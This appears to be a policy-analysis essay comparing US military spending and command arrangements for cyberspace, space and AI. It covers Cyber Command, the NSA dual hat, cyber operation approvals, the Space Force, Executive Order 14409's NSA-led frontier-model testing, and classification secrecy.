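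For years the command controlled little of the money spent on its behalf. The services paid for its teams and major equipment, while its own budget of about $600 million went mostly to its headquarters. Congress granted it wider budget powers in the fiscal 2022 defence authorisation act, and these took effect when Congress passed the fiscal 2024 appropriations in March 2024 (DefenseScoop, 2024). The command now plans and manages spending for the whole Cyber Mission Force, which is unusual for a combatant command. The Pentagon used the new powers to set aside $6 billion for cyber research and equipment in its next five-year plan, according to Inside Defense.

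Lawmakers sometimes push for more money than the Pentagon wants. At a 2026 hearing, Representative Pat Fallon questioned whether the budget request for Cyber Command reflected the urgency of the threat, MeriTalk reported.

AI has some of the same budget arrangements. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee that the Maven Smart System was becoming a "program of record", an established programme with its own place in long-term budget plans. To support his case, he credited Maven and a related data platform with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in a current war. But no command defends military AI spending as a whole before Congress.

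### Cyberspace

Cyber Command had a budget of about $120 million in fiscal 2010, its first year, according to *Alexander Details U.S. Cyber Command Gains* (Garamone, 2010). The Washington Times (2012) put the fiscal 2012 budget at $154 million. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested $4.1 billion for the command, according to the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026). That is about 34 times the first budget.

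Much of this growth is money transferred from the services. The command's published request rose to about $1.6 billion in fiscal 2024, when the services' programmes moved to it. The totals also vary by source. Federal Budget IQ's *DOD's FY24 Cyber Budget* gives $3 billion for the command that year. For fiscal 2027, MeriTalk's *From Golden Dome to Drones* counts only $2.1 billion in discretionary funding, the part of the budget Congress approves annually. Using that figure, the command's budget has grown about 18-fold since 2010.

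The Pentagon's overall cyber spending is harder to trace. In early 2011 it gave Congress three different totals for fiscal 2012: $2.3 billion, $2.8 billion and $3.2 billion. GAO, the congressional watchdog, found in *Defense Department Cyber Efforts* (2011) that none fully counted spending on attack or espionage, which the Pentagon paid for through classified intelligence budgets. The $2.8 billion total also left out Cyber Command, because the Pentagon was still setting up the command when it prepared the figures. When GAO asked the four services for complete estimates, only the Army provided one it considered complete. GAO recommended common definitions and a single office to add up the spending.

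Later totals are larger and probably cover more activities. Nextgov's *Pentagon looks to mature Cyber Command with FY17 budget* (2016) reports a Pentagon request of $6.7 billion for fiscal 2017. The request was $13.5 billion for fiscal 2024, $15.1 billion for fiscal 2026 and $20.5 billion for fiscal 2027. These recent totals include classified programmes, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* (2025) explains, but the details are in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot check what the Pentagon counts.

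### Offence and defence

The best-known figure on the balance between offence and defence comes from a 2017 Reuters investigation, in which senior intelligence officials said that about 90 percent of federal spending on cyber programmes went to offensive efforts (Fortune, 2017). Rick Ledgett, the departing deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), confirmed the figure on the record and agreed that the balance was lopsided (Lincoln Daily News, *A scramble at Cisco exposes uncomfortable truths about U.S. cyber defense*).

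Ledgett was in a position to know, but the figure cannot describe all federal cyber spending. The Office of Management and Budget counted about $14.4 billion of federal cybersecurity spending for fiscal 2018, excluding some sensitive activities. If that were the defensive 10 percent, offence would have cost about $130 billion, more than six times the Pentagon's entire cyber request for fiscal 2027. The officials were probably describing a narrower set of programmes, perhaps those of the intelligence agencies. They also counted listening to communications as offensive, so the 90 percent includes much ordinary spying. The figure is reasonable evidence that the agencies spent far more on getting into other people's systems than on protecting systems at home, but it does not show how much they spent on preparing attacks.

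The same Reuters report cited the secret 2013 intelligence budget leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. It allotted 8 percent to "enhanced cyber security" and 72 percent to collecting strategic intelligence and fighting violent extremism. An internal budget document is better evidence than an official's estimate, but these percentages are shares of all the intelligence spending the budget covered, including work unrelated to computers. The 8 percent therefore shows that cyber defence was a small part of intelligence spending, but doesn't give the ratio of cyber offence to cyber defence.

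The Pentagon's published accounts, by contrast, show most of the money going to defence. Of the $20.5 billion for fiscal 2027, $12.1 billion (59 percent) is for cybersecurity, $7.7 billion (38 percent) for operations and $633 million for research. Operations include defensive missions as well as attacks, so the defensive share is higher than 59 percent. Yet these categories may not be stable. Operations made up 55 percent of the fiscal 2024 request and 36 percent two years later, and it is unclear how much of that drop was relabelling.

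Both sets of figures can be right, because the intelligence agencies pay for much of the spying and the Pentagon has its own enormous networks to protect. Most of the Pentagon's cybersecurity money goes to its own encryption, weapons and networks and to the security of its contractors. The public may benefit indirectly, but a hospital or a small software company would need help from elsewhere.

### Space

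The Space Force's budget has grown faster than the Pentagon's cyber budget. Its fiscal 2027 request is $71.1 billion, up 124 percent from the $31.6 billion Congress provided for fiscal 2026, according to the Department of the Air Force (2026). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Poised for 80 Percent Funding Boost in 2027 Budget* reports a smaller rise because it starts from a higher figure for 2026.

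In *The Presidential Budget Request for FY2027 asks for nearly double the funding*, Shawn Barnes, a retired Air Force colonel writing for an advocacy group, calls the request "approximately 450% larger" than the Space Force's first budget. Taken literally, that puts the first budget at about $13 billion. If he meant 4.5 times as large, it was about $16 billion. Either way, the budget had at least doubled by fiscal 2026, and the new request would more than double it again. The early budgets were not all new money, since the Space Force took over satellite programmes that the Air Force had been paying for.

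The extra money would buy more of what the service already operates. Spending on satellite communications would rise from $4.1 billion to $8.6 billion, and on launches from $2.4 billion to $5.3 billion. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) includes more than $75 billion for space across the whole department.

### AI and autonomy

The Pentagon requested $58.5 billion in fiscal 2027 for AI and the networks that connect commanders with forces in every domain. The largest item is $46 billion for computing infrastructure, which officials call the AI Arsenal. Another $6.8 billion would put AI into existing equipment and office systems, $2.3 billion would pay for Maven and a related targeting network, and $2.2 billion would fund research.

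The infrastructure money would buy data centres of three sizes. Stanley described national centres of more than 100 megawatts, regional centres of more than 10 megawatts for individual commands and intelligence agencies, and units that could travel by truck or ship. The national centres would let the Pentagon train "the largest, most complex foundational AI models" on classified data. It now mostly buys models from companies. If it trained its own, it would also be responsible, as their developer, for finding dangerous behaviour before anyone used them.

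The programme is nearly new. The news site Defence Blog found no money for it in the procurement accounts for fiscal 2025 or 2026. A separate $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence" has almost no public explanation beyond a promise to "accelerate disruptive capabilities".

The request for autonomous and remotely operated systems is almost as large, at $54 billion. Much of it would go through the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which replaced an earlier drone programme, Replicator, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The group's budget would rise from $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 to $54.6 billion, a 242-fold increase. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described this as apparently the largest one-year rise for any defence programme or office. This budget overlaps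 with the $54 billion request, so adding the two would count many drones twice. The Pentagon's drone plan includes $16.9 billion for buying unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defences against them and $13.5 billion for supplying them in wartime.

AI spending also appears under other headings. Cyber Command's AI programme would grow from $5 million to $138 million, according to ExecutiveGov, and the cyber budget can include AI projects too. No published figure gives total military AI spending without omissions or double counting.

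Most of the AI and drone money depends on a bill that Congress may never pass. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) places the entire $46 billion for AI infrastructure and $39.2 billion of the $54 billion for autonomous systems in a separate $350 billion request. Those sums are at least 79 percent of the AI request and 73 percent of the autonomy request. The Pentagon expected Congress to approve the $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets some budget bills pass the Senate with a simple majority. SpacePolicyOnline's *Space Force Funding Could Be Record High, If Congress Agrees* notes that no Congress has passed more than two reconciliation bills, and that this one had already passed two.

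### Civilian spending

Civilian cyber budgets have barely moved. GovWin IQ's *Civilian Agency Cybersecurity Budgets Vary Widely in the FY 2027 Budget* reports that civilian agencies' cybersecurity spending rose by $168 million, or 1.4 percent, in fiscal 2026, which implies a 2025 level of about $12 billion. It also reports that the administration's fiscal 2027 proposal would return spending to nearly that level. The Pentagon's $20.5 billion is therefore about 1.7 times the civilian total, up from about 1.2 times the year before.

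This comparison is imperfect because the civilian total covers many departments' cybersecurity spending, including the protection of their own computers. Only part of it pays for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and companies defend themselves. The gap looks wider for the work CISA does. In 2017 President Trump proposed about $1.5 billion for cyber defence at the Department of Homeland Security, where Congress created CISA the following year. The Pentagon had just requested $6.7 billion for cyber, about 4.5 times as much.

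Cybersecurity budgets are also a poor guide to spending on AI safety. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, which is mostly separate from protecting government networks. One percent of the Pentagon's AI infrastructure request is $460 million, enough to employ more than 1,500 researchers for a year at $300,000 each. Data centres are expensive and safety testing depends more on skilled people, so comparing dollars would exaggerate the difference in effort. The Pentagon would also do some testing itself, since its request includes money to evaluate AI tools and validate autonomous systems. The request gives no separate amount for this work, and the stated purpose of testing new systems is to "expedite delivery".

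### Would the money have come anyway?

Spending on a technology usually rises as the technology spreads, so the Pentagon might have spent just as much without talking about domains. The years before each declaration offer some support for this view. The Pentagon had a department-wide programme for protecting its information by 1998, six years before the Joint Chiefs listed cyberspace as a domain. Its task force for network operations had a $26 million budget in the early 2000s, less than a quarter of what Cyber Command received in 2010. But the 2008 breach of military networks would have been a reason to spend more whether or not cyberspace was called a domain.

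The Pentagon still had no complete total for cyber spending in 2011, after it had declared cyberspace a domain, so spending before and after the declaration cannot be properly compared. Recognizing the domain helped create demand for a total, which then made cyber spending look as if it had just begun. Space has a similar problem, because the Air Force spread satellite money through its budget before the Space Force existed.

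The latest budget allows a different test because it includes Pentagon requests for both AI and established domains. The table compares these requests with the department's whole budget and with civilian cybersecurity. The 2026 figures are what Congress provided, except that the cyberspace figure is the Pentagon's request and the civilian cybersecurity figure is an estimate from the percentages above.

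| | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Pentagon budget | $1,009 billion | $1,450 billion | +44% |
| Space Force | $31.6 billion | $71.1 billion | +124% |
| Pentagon cyberspace activities | $15.1 billion | $20.5 billion | +36% |
| AI infrastructure | None in procurement accounts | $46 billion | New |
| Autonomous warfare group | $0.2 billion | $54.6 billion | 242-fold |
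| Civilian cybersecurity | About $12.2 billion | About $12 billion | −1% |

Formal recognition as a domain is neither necessary nor sufficient for a surge in spending. Cyberspace has been a domain for years and has a full command to argue for it, yet its share of the Pentagon's budget would fall from 1.5 to 1.4 percent. AI and drones would gain the most, though neither is a domain.

Technology alone does not explain the pattern either, because civilian agencies face many of the same hackers as the Pentagon but their cybersecurity budgets stayed flat. The difference may reflect the administration's general preference for defence spending more than anything specific to cyberspace, since the whole Pentagon budget would grow by 44 percent.

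For AI, the Pentagon gives both kinds of reasons. It says in its budget documents that units buy computing hardware piecemeal and wastefully, which would justify a shared system in any large organisation. Private companies also spent more than $400 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, by Stanley's account, so a large military request was likely in any case. But the documents also present the AI Arsenal as a way to win an "AI arms race", and Stanley justified it by pointing to estimates that China's government had invested $150 billion to $300 billion in energy and computing. This rivalry helps explain why the Pentagon wants to own so much of the infrastructure rather than rent it.

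Status as an established domain may make funding more dependable without making it grow as quickly. About $59 billion of the Space Force's request is in the regular budget, and SpacePolicyOnline reports that the House Appropriations Committee approved 94 percent of that amount. Without a reconciliation bill, the Space Force could still receive well over $50 billion, but the AI request would shrink to at most $12.5 billion unless Congress found the money elsewhere.

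## Who commands cyber, space and AI

Cyber Command, for which the Pentagon now requests $4.1 billion a year, began as a subordinate part of Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces. Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered Strategic Command to set it up on 23 June 2009. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of a Subordinate Unified U.S. Cyber Command Under U.S. Strategic Command* (2009), Gates argued that the armed forces' growing dependence on cyberspace had created a new kind of risk. He wanted a single command that had the technical skill to deal with this risk and could also support civilian authorities and allies. The memo reorganised Strategic Command's existing powers without adding to them.

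The new headquarters absorbed two task forces, one that defended military networks and one that planned attacks on others' networks. Donald Rumsfeld had separated these jobs in 2004, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *Our History*. Gates wanted the command to start work by October 2009, but it did not start until 21 May 2010.

For Cyber Command's first eight years, its leader answered to the head of Strategic Command. Congress authorised a full combatant command in 2016 and President Trump ordered the promotion the following year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The promotion took effect on 4 May 2018, and the head of Cyber Command then reported directly to the defense secretary, like the commanders for Europe or the Pacific.

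### One officer, two jobs

Gates also recommended that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) command the new headquarters. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Every permanent head of Cyber Command since 2010 has held both posts, an arrangement known as the "dual hat".

Cyber Command originally had few people or tools of its own, so the Pentagon placed it beside the NSA at Fort Meade in Maryland and let it borrow the agency's staff, equipment and expertise. The shared leadership was supposed to be temporary, as Perez wrote for MeriTalk.

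A more lasting reason is that both organisations need much the same intelligence, as Axios' *How firing the NSA leader could lead to Cyber Command's split* (2025) explains. Before a military team can disrupt a foreign network, somebody has to break into it and learn how it works, and the NSA has often already done this to spy. But the command may want to disable a network that the NSA would rather leave running so that it can keep listening, a conflict MeriTalk describes based on a 2017 GAO review. Under the dual hat, the person who leads both organisations decides between them.

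GAO's *The Evolution of CYBERCOM* (2017) reports that Pentagon officials said having one person lead both the NSA and Cyber Command improved coordination and led to quicker decisions. Others feared that the NSA would favour Cyber Command over the other combatant commands, and that the two jobs were too much for one person. The review leaned towards the military's view. Lawfare's *Separating NSA and CYBERCOM?* criticised GAO for leaving out the wider intelligence community, which has its own stake in how the government uses access to a foreign system.

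The best-informed supporters of a single leader for Cyber Command and the NSA have usually held the joint post themselves. General Paul Nakasone, who held it from 2018 to 2024, said that a review under President Biden had found "compelling evidence" for keeping it. Lieutenant General William Hartman, who led both bodies in an acting capacity in 2025, told senators that the arrangement let him act quickly and with unity of effort. Their experience makes their views valuable, but officials rarely argue for reducing their own authority. Critics in the intelligence agencies complain that Cyber Command hoards the NSA's resources, and some dislike having a serving officer run the world's largest spy agency, according to The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader*.

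A different objection is that the NSA already has a conflict of interest, because it breaks into computers abroad while advising Americans on how to secure theirs. In 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks, a review group appointed by President Obama proposed giving Cyber Command a leader separate from the NSA's and turning the NSA's defensive branch, the Information Assurance Directorate, into a separate agency within the Pentagon (Scoop, 2013). The group made the second proposal to end a perceived conflict with the NSA's offensive missions, according to Tom's Guide's *Obama Panel Recommends Huge Changes to NSA*.

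The Obama administration announced that it would keep a single commander before it published the group's report, as *White House to keep NSA, cyber oversight together* (2013) describes. In 2016 the NSA combined its defensive and spying branches. The emptywheel post *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President’s Review Group Recommendation* (2016) pointed out that this was the opposite of the group's advice. The NSA set up a Cybersecurity Directorate in 2019 but kept it within the agency.

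*Should Cyber Command and the NSA Have Separate Leadership?* (Di Pane, 2019) noted a widespread belief that the dual hat would inevitably end. Trump tried to force a split in the last weeks of his first term, and his advisers considered one again before his second. In April 2025 he fired General Timothy Haugh, who led both organisations, and experts told Axios that a split had become easier.

The arrangement was meant to help a new command through its first years, but by that autumn the administration had dropped the idea of ending it. Senior officials had concluded that dissolving it would take up to three years and rebuilding the two organisations another three, The Record reported. The defence act that Trump signed in December 2025 bars the Pentagon from spending money to reduce Cyber Command's responsibilities or authorities, which in effect preserves the dual hat, according to The Record's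 *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command*. Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd, whom the Senate confirmed to both posts in 2026, had promised only to be objective about the question, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump’s cyber chief pick tells lawmakers he’ll assess efficacy of Cybercom-NSA dual-hat*.

### Who approves a cyber operation

Until 2018, Cyber Command needed agreement from much of the government before it could act outside military networks. President Obama's 2012 directive on cyber operations required several departments to review proposals and the president to approve any operation likely to have significant consequences. Diplomats could object that an attack would pass through an ally's servers, and intelligence officials that it would expose their access. Commanders complained that they hardly ever got an answer in time.

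Three changes in 2018 moved decisions about cyber operations down the chain of command. In March, Cyber Command published a strategy of "persistent engagement", which became part of the Pentagon's policy of "defend forward". Under this policy, US operators enter foreign networks and disrupt hostile activity "as close as possible to the origin", without waiting for it to reach American systems. The strategy called for many small operations, whereas the Obama administration's approval process suited a few large ones.

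In August, Trump replaced the Obama directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). It lets the president delegate authority over certain operations to the defense secretary, who can pass it on to the head of Cyber Command. Other departments still have a say, but fewer opportunities to hold up an operation. The memorandum is classified, so most of what the public knows about it comes from officials' descriptions.

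The third change was in the law. A president normally has to sign a written finding before the government carries out a covert action, a secret operation abroad that it does not intend to acknowledge. "Traditional military activities" are exempt, and government lawyers had argued about whether secret cyber operations away from a battlefield qualified. The defence act of August 2018 settled the argument in the Pentagon's favour. The resulting statute, reproduced in Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021), exempts operations that form part of an approved military plan, defend the United States or the Pentagon against malicious cyber activity, or support military information work. Another section of the act gave advance authority to respond to sustained cyber campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea or Iran.

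Cyber Command first used its wider freedom on a large scale in 2018, when it worked with the NSA in a joint group to protect the midterm elections from Russian interference. This freedom lets it act faster, but fewer people outside the Pentagon now examine an operation beforehand. The Pentagon must notify Congress of sensitive operations, but may do so up to 48 hours afterward. Where the secretary has delegated the decision, the same officer can oversee intelligence gathering on a target, plan the attack and approve it.

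### A service for space, and perhaps one for cyber

Cyberspace has a military command but no service of its own, while space now has both. In 2017 the House of Representatives proposed a separate "Space Corps", against the wishes of the Air Force and Defense Secretary Jim Mattis, who thought it would add bureaucracy. The idea lapsed until President Trump took it up in 2018. The Pentagon revived US Space Command in August 2019, and on 20 December Trump signed the law that created the Space Force. Congress placed the new service inside the Department of the Air Force, much as the Marine Corps is part of the Department of the Navy.

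The Senate Armed Services Committee proposes an active strength of 13,200 for the Space Force in fiscal 2027, compared with 469,000 for the Army. Although the Space Force is small, its chief sits on the Joint Chiefs of Staff and its officers spend their careers on space. Cyber Command, in contrast, depends on people from four other services, which recruit, train and promote them by different standards.

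This bothers advocates of a separate Cyber Force. Joshua Stiefel, a former congressional staff member, told a National Academies committee in November 2025 that "we build our services to align to the warfighting domains", and that cyber was the only domain without its own service. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former CYBERCOM Commanders Urge Caution on Push for New Military Cyber Service* reports the hearing. Stiefel also complained that the Pentagon had the same shortages of trained people as 15 years earlier. His second argument is much stronger than the first, which relies on a label from the 2000s to justify reorganising the armed forces today.

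Nakasone agreed about the shortages and recalled that he could not get the services to train people to the standard he needed. But he and Haugh opposed a new service and preferred the CYBERCOM 2.0 reforms, which give the command more control over training and staffing, on the model of Special Operations Command. Haugh added that the Space Force can claim everything above a certain altitude, but cyber work has no similar boundary. The Pentagon has about 225,000 cyber personnel, by a broad count, and 15,000 networks. Haugh feared that a service responsible for all those networks would spend its time looking after them and neglect combat.

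In June 2026 a commission run by two Washington think tanks published a detailed plan for a military cyber service. It proposed about 20,000 active-duty troops, up to 5,000 National Guard members and 6,000 civilians, at a starting cost of $10 billion to $11 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of a Potential Cyber Military Service* (2026). The research service also cites estimates that a cyber service could cost $20 billion a year to run, about 2.6 times the $7.7 billion the Pentagon requested for cyberspace operations in fiscal 2027. The commission's task was to recommend how to organise a cyber service, so its report is weak evidence on whether to have one.

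Later that month, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand tried to add a Cyber Force within the Department of the Army to the annual defence bill. She lost in committee by 14 votes to 13, with support from nine Democrats and four Republicans, according to Nextgov's *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate* (2026). Opponents mainly argued that Congress should wait for the National Academies study, due in late 2026, which does consider whether a new service is advisable. The Record's *Cyber Force not included in Senate defense policy roadmap* reports that Senator Mike Rounds, who chairs the cyber subcommittee, added that AI was changing how forces do cyber work. China has had a separate Cyberspace Force since April 2024.

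The committee's bill would permit the Pentagon to establish a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Combatant Command, which is close to an AI command. It would presumably direct drones and other unmanned weapons, not the language models that worry most AI safety researchers. Still, it would give one branch of military AI a commander before anyone had declared AI a domain.

### The Pentagon's AI offices

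No AI office has ever directed operations, and the Pentagon has repeatedly changed its mind about how important its central one should be. That office began in 2018 as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, under the chief information officer. It then moved up to report to the deputy secretary, as Congress had ordered in the defence act for fiscal 2021. In 2022 the Pentagon merged the center with its data office and its team of software specialists to form the CDAO. In 2025 the CDAO moved down to report to the undersecretary for research and engineering, and it stayed there when it became the Super Intelligence Office.

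The Pentagon's specialists in responsible AI also worked in these offices. In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles, which require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in ways they did not intend. A small team at the center, and later a division of the CDAO, turned the principles into training, guidance and a public toolkit for programme managers.

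Sitting with the engineers let the team raise problems while a system was still being designed. But it worked for the office in charge of spreading AI through the armed forces, and had no independent reporting line to the deputy secretary. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth redefined "responsible AI", calling for models free of ideological "tuning" and of company usage policies that would limit lawful military uses. His version is mostly about removing other people's restrictions on AI, whereas the five principles were mostly about whether a system works as intended and stays under control.

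### Who judges frontier models

Civilians had the leading role at first. President Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 made the AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, the government's main contact for companies that wanted their models tested. The institute was to examine whether a model could assist cyberattacks, help someone make biological or chemical weapons, or behave maliciously on its own. The memorandum gave classified testing to agencies that held the relevant secrets. The NSA's AI Security Center would test whether models could assist cyberattacks, and the Energy Department would examine nuclear and radiological risks.

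The institute had already signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. It remained the companies' main contact after the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), changed the balance. Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos proved able to find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software.

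The order's aims, set out in Section 1, are to promote AI innovation and strengthen cybersecurity, and with them America's "global AI dominance". Section 2 divides the work of defending computer systems among several agencies. The Pentagon protects its own networks. CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, issues directives to other civilian agencies and helps hospitals, banks and utilities get defensive tools. The Treasury leads the creation of a software-flaw clearinghouse, now known as Gold Eagle.

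Section 3 of the order covers frontier models. The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) must jointly "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" to measure models' cyber abilities, and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes "such a determination" and must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other Pentagon representatives as appropriate. NIST is not on that list. The order names it only at the start of section 3, among the bodies to consult on the whole section, and does not mention CAISI.

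Grammatically, "such a determination" refers to the threshold, but the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reads it as also letting the director decide whether a particular model qualifies. On either reading, the NSA makes the decisive judgement.

The rest of section 3 is voluntary. Developers may ask the government whether a model is covered, give it up to 30 days' access before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Trump refused to sign that version because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The order also cannot be read as creating a mandatory licence for new models. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used separate export-control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

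Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Section 5 is mostly standard legal language, but it means that the order brings no new money and creates no right that a company could enforce in court if it disagreed with the NSA's judgement.

| | October 2024 memorandum | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Main contact for companies | AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) | None named |
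| Classified tests of cyber ability | NSA | NSA, with the Treasury and CISA |
| Who sets a threshold for special attention | Nobody | NSA director |
| Role of NIST | Leads voluntary testing, through the institute | Consulted |
| Risks considered | Cyber, biological, chemical, nuclear, autonomous behaviour | Cyber |

The order does not abolish civilian testing. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the new assessments may build on CAISI's existing evaluations, so civilian scientists might still do much of the testing while an intelligence chief decides what the results mean.

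There are good reasons to involve the NSA. Few organisations know as much about breaking into computers, and it can compare a model's abilities with what foreign hackers are doing. Secrecy also helps keep the tests valid, because published questions would end up in training data and later models would score well without being any more capable. The NSA also already has the staff, clearances and secure computers, so it can get more done in 30 days than an agency that must borrow them.

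The drawbacks fall first on the companies. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, objected that a developer can decline to join the programme but cannot refuse the label, because the NSA applies it using a test that nobody outside can see or contest. This is formally true, though without the developer's cooperation the agency would normally have to wait until a model was available to customers before testing it. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, observes that secret criteria avoid the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards, and thinks foreign developers may hesitate to hand their models to an American spy agency. The government has not published the framework setting out what companies will have to agree to.

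The loss of independence is more serious, and it follows from the dual hat. The NSA director decides how much hacking ability makes a model a matter of national concern, and also runs the armed forces' hacking as head of Cyber Command. A model that finds unknown flaws faster than anyone can fix them is a danger to American hospitals and banks, but it is also a very useful tool for Cyber Command. Three days after the order, Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum directing the national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

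An NSA director who wants early access to capable models has a reason to set the threshold low, and one who wants a particular flaw-finding ability to remain available has a reason not to press a company to limit it. Officials from CISA and the White House can dispute the director's choice, but the order does not give them a vote. The order does require protections on how the government may use the models it receives, and none of this shows that the NSA has judged a model unfairly.

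A civilian body would also have weaknesses as the judge. CAISI has less access to intelligence than the NSA, and it belongs to a department whose job is to promote American business. The United Kingdom also put its AI Security Institute in a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and relies on cooperation with the intelligence agencies for secret material. In the United States, the NSA could keep running the classified tests while a body with no hacking mission set the threshold. That would resemble the separation of attack from defence that Obama's review group wanted in 2013, and it would require only an amendment to the order, without a six-year reorganisation of Fort Meade.

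## Secrecy, and who can check safety claims

The NSA judges frontier models with a test that almost nobody outside the government can examine. Such secrecy is common once armed forces take up a technology, because American classification rules cover military matters broadly. President Obama's 2009 classification order allowed officials to classify information if its release could damage national security and it fell into one of eight categories, which included weapons, military plans, and the capabilities and vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security.

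A security company that sells a program for finding software flaws will advertise what it can do, and customers will complain openly when it fails. If a military command adopts the same program for attacking foreign networks, it becomes a weapon. Officials can then classify its existence because it is a capability, and its failures because they are vulnerabilities. They can also classify the rules for using it, as they did with NSPM-13, because an opponent could learn from them what to expect. Anyone who draws on a classified document must carry its markings into the new one, so training notes, test results and accident reports become classified too. Officials have an incentive to overclassify, because they may go to prison for revealing a secret but rarely suffer for classifying a harmless document.

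Cyber operations have an extra reason for secrecy, because an opponent who learns how an attack works can often block it. A tank's armour, by contrast, still protects it when an opponent knows how thick it is. Domain status is not the only cause of secrecy, though, because spies were active in both cyberspace and space before commanders were. The US government kept the existence of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs its spy satellites, secret from 1961 to 1992.

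### Complaints from inside

Some of the strongest criticism of cyber secrecy came from people who had spent their careers keeping secrets. Michael Hayden, a retired Air Force general who had directed both the NSA and the CIA, wrote of cyber information in *The Future of Things “Cyber”* (2011), "This stuff is overprotected." He found it far easier to learn from US agencies about physical threats than about cyber threats. Companies and individuals owned most of the networks at risk, and he thought they would not change their habits until the government told them more.

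Hayden also thought secrecy hurt the government itself. He described small meetings in Washington where officials heard about an operational need and a proposed solution, then could not decide what to do because nobody had worked out the legal and policy consequences. No two policymakers seemed to leave with the same understanding of the discussion. He argued that good policy needed a consensus based on informed discussion, which was impossible without common knowledge. He submitted an updated version of the essay to the House Intelligence Committee that October as *The Cyber Threat* (Hayden, 2011).

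Hayden was less sure about the domain label. He said he thought of cyber as a domain, like everyone else who had worn a US uniform, and found the idea liberating when planning operations. But he said some officials saw the label as a clever way to hide unanswered questions about sovereignty, such as whether the United States could act on computers inside another country.

General James Cartwright, who retired in 2011 as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained to Reuters that year that a secret weapon cannot deter anyone, because people are not afraid of something they do not know exists. He wanted opponents to know more about American weapons, whereas Hayden was mainly concerned that defenders knew too little about threats. Neither was asking for outsiders to review Cyber Command's own mistakes.

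Space commanders mostly shared Cartwright's concern. General John Hyten, who had led both Air Force Space Command and Strategic Command, said in 2021 that the Pentagon was ridiculously overclassified and that deterrence does not happen in the classified world. General John Raymond, the first head of the Space Force, also complained of overclassification. Many space projects were special access programmes, which exclude anyone not on an approved list, even people with top secret clearance. Commanders could not easily plan with allies, or even with other American units, that were not allowed to know what a satellite could do.

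The Pentagon responded with a new policy, which deputy defense secretary Kathleen Hicks signed at the end of 2023 and officials announced in January 2024. It replaced rules that were about 20 years old and made it easier to move programmes from special access to ordinary levels of classification. John Plumb, the assistant secretary for space policy, said the purpose was to share more within the armed forces, and eventually with allies and industry. He did not promise to tell the public more, and the policy itself is classified.

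Space is a poor precedent for anyone who hopes that the armed forces will eventually open up about AI safety. Treating space as a place to fight created pressure for openness, because forces that fight together have to share information. But this helped people the Pentagon needed as partners, and did very little for academics who wanted to check claims about satellites.

### What is now secret about AI

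The Federal Register text of Executive Order 14409 lets officials share results from the classified cyber test with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but nobody outside the government has a right to see them.

The order did not require secrecy for the voluntary framework, which sets the terms on which companies give the government early access to their models. The White House said it had finished the framework by its 1 August 2026 deadline. An official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this did not mean the administration would "broadcast" it to everyone. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that reviewed it at a meeting in Washington on 4 August.

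Some of the contents leaked the same day. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them.

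Those details are enough to show why outside review would be useful. A safety researcher might object that open models deserve more attention because a developer cannot recall one after release. Someone else might reply that a voluntary scheme could never cover them properly. Both could make their case without classified information, and publishing a vague definition would not tell a foreign spy how the government tests for hacking ability.

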